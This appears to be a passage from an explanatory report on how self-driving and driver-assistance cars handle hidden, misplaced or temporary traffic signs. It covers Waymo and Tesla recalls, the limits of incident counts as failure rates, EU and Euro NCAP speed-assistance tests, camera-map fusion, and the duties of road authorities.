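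NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to give the position of the relevant signs and signals in each incident and to explain the software's decisions. This information would help distinguish failures to detect a sign from wrong decisions about how to respond to it. The published summaries don't give these details for each incident, so the number of incidents that involved a hidden stop sign remains unknown.

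### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
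| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

The Phoenix events come closest to a failure of sign recognition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. This could mean that the software missed the signs, misread them, or read them but applied them to a different ramp. The report doesn't mention whether any signs were covered, rotated or misplaced. The road authority had planned the closures, so an up-to-date list of them could have kept the cars out even if the software read no signs. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

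Waymo said that in the Bay Area its cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because it rated another hazard as more dangerous.

The seven Bay Area cars ran closely related software, so they may have shared a weakness. One good update can correct every car in a fleet, but when one car has just failed, a second will probably fail in the same situation.

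Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated its software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The 11 incidents in October and November therefore came after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none of them caused a collision or injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents the DMV cited. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless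 cars over the closed lanes and was still working on a fix at the end of November.

The police on Highway 280 were carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on zigzag across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes finding the manoeuvre confusing at first but slowing down anyway. A traffic break has no sign to read, so a car has to infer from the patrol cars' movements that it must stay behind them. It could detect every patrol car and still respond wrongly.

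### When a person directing traffic disappears from view

A second recall, in November 2026, does involve a blocked view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, and something then temporarily hid the officer. Rivers says the fault was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If that is what happened in the collision, the car detected the signal but lost track of it too soon.

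The production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a speed-limit sign in memory for a minute after it disappeared. That would be a poor rule for hand signals, because an officer may wave the car on seconds after stopping it. The software needs to store the last instruction and detect when it can't see whether that instruction has changed. In that case, waiting would usually be safer. Waymo completed its software update for this fault on 6 November.

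In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The incident shows how little time there can be to react when a parked vehicle blocks the view, but it is not evidence about sign recognition.

Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, shows more clearly than most of the traffic cases that a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flood and slowed but did not stop.

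### Driver-assistance systems that read signs

Two recalls of Tesla's driver-assistance software also concern what a car does at a sign. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs on every approach. Tesla had designed the software to do this, so the problem was the driving rule, not sign recognition. In 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software might not respond adequately to changes in posted speed limits. A car could fail in that way by missing a sign, or by reading it correctly and slowing too little. Tesla did not list trouble with hidden, turned or misplaced signs among the defects in either recall.

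Hidden, tilted and misplaced signs may cause more problems in ordinary cars than reported incidents suggest. When intelligent speed assistance shows a wrong limit, the driver may ignore it or not notice, and no regulator hears of it. Even after a crash, investigators would have to establish which limit the car displayed and why.

### Why incident counts don't give failure rates

When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025, it had one media report and none from the manufacturer. It considered earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Five weeks later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 documented incidents from the Austin school district alone.

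Austin could document so many cases because cameras on its buses film passing vehicles. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are many more cases than the known ones, since buses elsewhere may have no such cameras. Incidents involving hidden speed-limit signs are even less likely to be recorded, because no camera is there to film the cars that miss a sign behind a hedge. The lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that hedges do no harm.

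To calculate a failure rate, we also need to know how many times a car could have failed. The 12 citations in the school-bus recall fell within 51 days. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 14.6 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation, but most of those miles involved no school bus. If a car met a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, the citations would amount to about 0.8% of encounters, compared with 8% if it met one every 100,000 miles. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to choose between these estimates.

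Even then, citations would give only a minimum count, because a car can pass a bus without being cited. The first event in Waymo's recall report, for example, did not lead to a citation.

A small number of incidents without injuries is also weak evidence of safety. None of the 11 freeway incidents in October and November led to a collision. If the incidents were independent, the collision risk could still be as high as 24% per incident, at 95% confidence. Three happened on the same day, so they probably weren't independent, and the uncertainty is larger.

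### A low crash rate alongside repeated failures

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer also pointed to the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries when announcing the school-bus recall.

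This result is compatible with repeated failures at signs and closures because most such failures don't injure anyone. An injury requires someone to be in the car's path and the car to fail to avoid them. According to Waymo's recall report, the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed school buses. If cars met 1,000 stopped buses, wrongly passed 5% of them and injured someone in one of every 500 such passes, they would commit 50 violations and cause an average of 0.1 injury crashes.

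An overall crash rate also includes many kinds of crash that have nothing to do with signs. If human drivers had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, a fleet with 82% fewer would have 180. Ten more crashes in closed lanes would raise this to 190, still 81% fewer than the human drivers. A dangerous weakness around roadworks could therefore barely change the total. Waymo's analysis also ends in June 2026, before the autumn incidents.

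Human drivers make some of the same mistakes. In the Austin case, five other vehicles also passed the school bus, so judging Waymo against perfect obedience would make it look worse relative to human drivers than it is. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often people improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the figures aren't in the recall report.

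The risk also falls on particular people, such as road workers in a closed lane, who depend on traffic staying out of it. Fewer crashes at ordinary junctions don't make them any safer. Government Technology quotes a letter describing a Waymo car that passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. California's DMV likewise acted before any injury, citing the workers, vehicles and equipment in the construction zones that the cars had entered.

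## Approval tests, maps and road maintenance as safeguards

An approval test can keep a poor system off the road, whereas recalls and bans come after a failure. European authorities test intelligent speed assistance (ISA) before they approve a new type of car, but the score excludes signs that are partly hidden, turned or ambiguously placed. Protection against those faults depends mostly on maps, the car's software and road maintenance.

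### The European approval test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets two main tests of how well a car determines the speed limit. In the first, the car passes at least three different numerical speed-limit signs, including an electronic one, and must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The testers use signs whose positions aren't in the car's map, to check that the car would recognise a temporary limit at roadworks.

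The second test is a 400 km drive on public roads, which the testers may end after 300 km if the score has settled. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is driven in darkness. The car must identify the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and for 80% of the distance on each type of road.

Both tests assume that a sign has the standard design and position, has no damage that materially changes how it looks, and is not even partly covered. They also assume that the camera has a clear view of the sign for one unbroken second. In the earlier example of the parked van, the sign was usable for only 0.36 seconds, so a car could miss it and still comply.

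On the long drive, the testers leave out any distance affected by a sign that has rotated, isn't upright, or is partly hidden by leaves or a parked vehicle. They also leave out distance affected by a sign that is missing, or placed so ambiguously that a driver new to the road wouldn't know whether it applied. But a manufacturer can ask them to count any of these stretches where its car got the limit right.

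Suppose 40 km of a 400 km route depend on faulty signs. The car is right for 323 of the other 360 km, or 89.7%, and fails. It is also right for 20 of the 40 km. If the testers agree to count those 20 km and leave out the 20 km it got wrong, the score becomes 343/380, or 90.3%, and the car passes despite being right for only 86% of the whole route. This is an extreme case. If hidden signs are as rare as in the Utah survey, leaving them out hardly changes the score, but a pass provides no evidence about how the car handles them.

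The European Commission describes ISA as a best-effort aid and holds the driver responsible for obeying the law. It also didn't want to require a car to do more than an average driver can. That is a fair reason to exempt signs that nobody can read. But people can read many turned or slightly covered signs, so the exemption is broader than this principle requires.

### Scoring by distance or by limit change

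Thatcham wants regulators to add event-based scoring because the worst car it tested passed the 90% mark by distance but mishandled about a quarter of the speed-limit changes. According to Awan, the reasoning is that drivers notice these errors, lose confidence and switch the system off, which removes its safety benefit. Thatcham's drives measured accuracy, not whether drivers switched the system off. The European rule requires manufacturers to report the share of time or distance that drivers have ISA switched on, and those figures could be used to test the claim.

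There is also a case for the existing distance-based measure, because it reflects how long a driver sees a wrong limit. An error that lasts to the next town counts for more than one that the car corrects after 100 m. The measure also catches false changes that Thatcham's event score can miss.

European approval considers how the car responds to individual signs as well as distance. The first test checks the display at each sign, but may involve only three signs. On the long drive, testers must check that the car adopts each new limit within a reasonable distance, but this check has no numerical threshold. A required event score would fill that gap.

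The test would also need a longer drive. If the speed limit changes every 5 km, a 400 km route has 80 changes, and a car that handles 80% of changes correctly could score about 9 percentage points higher or lower by chance. Over 2,000 km, that margin falls to about 4 points.

RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* explains that ISA was not compulsory in new cars in Britain when the EU requirement took full effect in 2024, although Awan and Autocar write that it is. Brake's *road safety community joins forces to call for mandatory safety features* shows that campaigners were still asking Britain to adopt the European rules two years later.

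### Longer drives from 2026

Until 2025, Euro NCAP tested how well cars displayed speed limits on a 100 km route, according to its *On-road driving*. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) now requires a laboratory to drive at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night. A car earns two points for showing the right limit over more than 80% of the distance and two for how it handles events, with a window of two seconds before or after each limit change.

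An event is any change in the real limit or in the limit shown on the dashboard. A car that adopts a limit from an exit ramp therefore loses marks. Unlike the European test, the accuracy rules also have no exemption for covered or turned signs.

The July 2026 version gives the pass mark for events as "> 80 -10%", which probably means 80% with a tolerance of ten percentage points. If so, a car with the MG's 74.3% could earn the points, unless false changes lowered its score.

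Only 5 to 10% of Euro NCAP's test route in each country is on urban roads, while at least 60% is on highways. Parked vans and side-road signs are probably most common in towns, so the route may contain few of them. The event score also covers only the types of speed limit that the manufacturer says its car can handle. Euro NCAP fits each test car with lidar, radar and extra cameras to establish the true limits, but a sign hidden from the car may be hidden from that equipment too.

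IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), an American test from an insurers' research institute, is still a draft. It uses standard signs on a straight, flat track in daylight and good weather. The test will show whether a car has a working system and warns properly, but it doesn't include hidden, tilted or misplaced signs.

### How cameras and maps cover for each other

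The European Commission considers a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the most reliable design. TomTom, which sells map data, argues in *ADAS Map Speed Limits* that a car probably can't reach 90% accuracy without it. In 2018, Euro NCAP's tests showed that systems combining cameras and maps could handle most limits tied to the time of day or an exit lane, according to ETSC's *Updated Euro NCAP tests reveal advances in traffic sign recognition technology* (2019). Most of the cars tested could also link a wet-weather limit to the windscreen wipers. These results don't show how often the systems got the limits right.

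A map is most useful when a hedge hides a permanent sign, because the limit is already stored. Suppose the camera fails at 5% of signs and the map is wrong at 4%. If these errors are independent, both fail at 0.2% of signs. But if nobody has reported the roadworks, the map is wrong at every new temporary sign, so both fail whenever the camera does, which is 5% of the time.

The European rule requires manufacturers to provide free map updates at least once a year for seven years, after which they may charge for them. A map compiled once a year has about an 88% chance of missing the temporary limit at roadworks that last six weeks. In the other 12% of cases, the map may keep that limit for months after the crew has gone, as one car's map apparently did in Sydney. Euro NCAP gives two points to cars that receive speed-limit data continuously and one to cars with updates at least every three months.

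Cars can also share what they detect. Euro NCAP awards points for sending and receiving warnings about construction zones, and the European sign test accepts live information from other vehicles. A car that reads a sign before a lorry blocks it could then send that information to the car behind.

### When the map says 80 and a half-hidden sign says 50

Suppose a car is driving at 80 km/h, the limit in its map. The camera detects a temporary sign half hidden by a branch and reads it as 50. The recogniser has a 70% chance of being right about the number, and there is a 20% chance that the roadworks have ended and the sign is out of date. The chance that the limit is 50 is therefore 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. For simplicity, the limit in this example is otherwise 80.

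| Rule in the software | Display | Result in 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the map | 80 | 30 km/h too high in 56 |
| Trust the camera | 50 | 30 km/h too low in 44 |
| Take the lower limit | 50 | 30 km/h too low in 44 |
| Tell the driver it is unsure | "50 ?" or "80 ?" | Driver has to decide in all 100 |

Trusting the map is probably the worst choice here, because a limit that is too high is likely to do more harm than one that is too low. A car at 80 has 2.6 times the kinetic energy it has at 50, and there may be workers on the road.

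Trusting the camera fits the European Commission's principle that a numerical sign on the road takes precedence over other information in the car. The principle is easy to apply when the sign is clean, but when it is half hidden, the software needs a confidence threshold for overriding the map with the camera's reading.

Taking the lower limit gives the same result in this case but not in others. If a road authority raises a limit from 50 to 80 and the map is out of date, a car that gives priority to its camera switches to 80 at the new sign. A car that always takes the lower limit shows 50 until the next map update. It would also adopt a 40 limit from an exit ramp whenever the camera wrongly assigned that sign to the main road.

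Under the European rule, if a covered, turned or ambiguous sign leaves the system without a speed limit, the system must signal this to the driver. It may also show an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark, which avoids presenting a wrong guess as certain. The driver may have seen the sign better or may know the road. But the rule requires a speeding warning only when the system has determined a limit, so an inattentive driver may get no warning when one would help.

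All of these rules depend on the camera detecting the sign. If the branch hides it completely, there is no disagreement to resolve, and the car displays 80 without indicating any uncertainty.

### Warnings, speed control and driverless cars

The best choice also depends on what the car does with the limit. Let p be the chance that 50 is right, H the harm from using 80 when the limit is 50, and L the harm from using 50 when the limit is 80. Using 50 is better when

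p > L / (L + H)

In a car that only gives warnings, L is small. If H is four times L, the car should use 50 whenever that reading is more than 20% likely to be right. In a car that brakes by itself, slowing for a wrong 50 could surprise the driver behind. If that makes L as large as H, the threshold rises to 50%. A reading that is 30% likely to be right would justify a warning but not automatic slowing.

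Under the European rule, a driver doing 80 in what the car identifies as a 50 zone gets a visual warning. Cars that use sound add an audible warning that starts after about three seconds and lasts five at most. False alarms may still lead drivers to stop listening. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that Palao of Euro NCAP doubts whether the audible warnings help at all. Drivers can switch ISA off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

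With speed control, the car begins to intervene within 1.5 seconds by cutting power and, in some cars, by braking. At the maximum permitted rate of 3 m/s², it would slow from 80 to 50 km/h in 2.8 seconds. The driver must be able to override this by pressing the accelerator harder, without having to push it to the floor. Some cruise control systems also adopt speed limits, and Euro NCAP gives them the same points whether or not they ask the driver to confirm a new limit. Confirmation is a simple safeguard against adopting a limit from another road's sign, provided the driver checks before agreeing.

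A driverless car has nobody to override it, and the ISA tests aren't designed to approve one. The European rule lets ISA switch off while an automated system controls the speed. Applying the rule's 90% standard to a driverless fleet that covers two million miles a week would allow the wrong speed limit for 200,000 of those miles.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Carlton and Eshete (2023) propose a much stricter standard. Tests would have to show that a vehicle at automation level 3 or above, where the system drives in at least some conditions, performs more than ten times better than a human driver. They don't specify how often human drivers misread or miss signs, so a tester would have to measure that first.

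### Impossible limits, withheld answers and restricted areas

Thatcham's proposed filter to reject speed limits that don't exist in a country would be easy to build, because the European rule includes a catalogue of each country's signs. Bulgaria's list has a numerical sign for 130 km/h and Belgium's stops at 120, so the filter would need the car's location. It would do little for partly hidden signs. If only the final zero is visible, the limit could still legally be any multiple of ten from 30 to 90.

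A stricter filter could reject limits that seem unlikely for the type of road. It might stop a car on a motorway from adopting a 30 limit meant for a side road, but it could also reject a temporary limit of 50. The filter is most likely to fail at roadworks, where limits are often unusual for the road and the map is least reliable.

Withholding doubtful readings works better if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Suppose a system gives 1,000 readings, 50 of them wrong, and a confidence threshold removes 30 of the wrong readings and 40 of the right ones. The error rate among the rest falls from 5% to 2.2%, though misattributed signs would still get through.

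Current tests give carmakers little reason to let a system withhold an answer when it is unsure. On a clean sign, failing to show a limit lowers the European distance score as much as showing a wrong one, so a guess can only help. On a hidden sign, a wrong guess doesn't lower the score, and the manufacturer can ask for credit for a right one. A test could change this by giving one point for a right answer, none for a question mark and minus three for a wrong answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the system had more than a 75% chance of being right.

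Companies can also restrict where a system operates. This suits robotaxis, which can stay within areas that the operator has mapped. Carlton and Eshete recommend that developers document the places and conditions for which they designed a system, and withdraw it if they can't reduce an unacceptable risk. Geographic limits hardly suit ISA, because drivers take their cars everywhere and, under the European rule, the system should work across the whole EU. These limits also don't help when a lorry blocks a sign inside the permitted area.

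### What road authorities can change

Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* (2023) calls for standard sign designs, placement at a consistent height and distance from the road, and maintenance that keeps signs visible and legible. These measures build on the earlier Australian and New Zealand trials. Austroads stresses that any change must also suit human drivers.

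Austroads reports broad industry support for refreshing electronic signs at least 200 times a second, while the European catalogue specifies at least 1,000. In the earlier example, the LEDs were lit for a fifth of each cycle and the camera's exposure lasted 1 millisecond. With those values, if the LEDs flash once per refresh, 40% of frames would catch some light at 200 refreshes a second, and all of them would at 1,000.

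Chidambara Raj and colleagues estimate that sign improvements would cost each Australian or New Zealand road agency between a million and tens of millions of dollars. The cost varies by sign because some need only new software and others need new hardware. The agencies hadn't supplied enough detail for a closer estimate. The researchers recommend making the changes gradually, mostly through existing maintenance programmes. They also note that camera makers are developing sensors that compensate for flicker.

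Clearing hidden signs should be far cheaper. At an assumed $200 per sign, clearing the view to all 134 obstructed signs in the Utah survey would cost about $27,000. Finding them among 97,314 signs would cost more, and the work would need repeating as branches grow back. But clearing signs helps every driver, including those in older cars without cameras, while a faster refresh rate mainly helps cameras.

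### Should signs or cars adapt?

*Implications of traffic sign recognition systems for road operators* (2018) argues that machine vision needs "readable" infrastructure. The opposing view is that carmakers chose to sell systems that read signs and should make them work on existing roads. Road authorities replace signs slowly, whereas a manufacturer can correct thousands of cars with one software update. Adapting every road to today's cameras could also waste money if the next generation doesn't need the changes.

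The better remedy depends on the fault. If a driver can read a sign turned by 20 degrees, it is reasonable to expect a carmaker to train its system to do the same. Training can't help with hidden digits or forgotten temporary signs. Those faults also mislead people, so correcting them is part of ordinary road maintenance rather than special help for carmakers.

The European rule doesn't score carmakers on hidden or ambiguously placed signs, and it only encourages countries to place signs correctly. National road law may impose stronger duties on authorities, but the approval process doesn't check whether they comply.

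### Dividing the duties

Carlton and Eshete's profile applies the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s general AI risk management framework to sign recognition. NIST hosts the document, which is version 0.0 and not a binding standard. It shows how a carmaker might divide the work of managing these risks. Under the profile, engineers describe the training data and its limits, testers include damaged signs in their plans, suppliers disclose known risks, and one specialist keeps a register of all risks. Senior managers decide which risks are acceptable and when to withdraw a system.

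The profile scores each risk by adding its likelihood, from 1 to 4, to its impact, from 1 to 3. A sign blocked by a tree or other object scores 6 and is the only risk on the list rated critical. A fallen sign scores 5 and a damaged one 4.

These scores are based on judgement rather than measurement. Blocked signs are scored as likely and damaged signs as unlikely, but the Utah survey found nearly five times as many signs with stickers or graffiti as obstructed ones. The ranking could still be right, because passing lorries block signs far more often than a survey of fixed obstructions would show. Adding the numbers also gives odd results, because a certain but minor fault scores 5, the same as a possible fault that could kill someone.

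For blocked and fallen signs, the profile recommends combining the camera with satellite positioning and stored sign data. That is sensible for permanent signs but weak for temporary ones. Its long list of responsible parties also leaves out the road authority, the one party that can cut the hedge or put the sign back up. A fuller division might look like this:

| Fault | Carmaker | Map supplier | Road authority |
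|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent sign behind a hedge | Show doubt if the number is unclear | Store the limit | Cut the hedge |
| Temporary sign behind lorries | Use readings from other cars | Send out the limit at once | Add a second sign across the road |
| Turned or tilted sign | Train on rotated pictures | Store the sign's original meaning | Straighten it |
| Sign left after roadworks | Report repeated conflicts with the map | Record when the work ended | Remove it |

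Carlton and Eshete already want cars to send manufacturers data about recognition failures. Passing the locations on to road authorities would be a small step. One conflict between camera and map may be a misreading, but if 50 cars report the same conflict at the same post, either the sign or the map probably needs correcting. The reports wouldn't need to include the driver's identity or the car's speed, which matters in Europe because the ISA rule restricts what a car may record or transmit about speeding. But they would miss any sign hidden so well that no car detected it.
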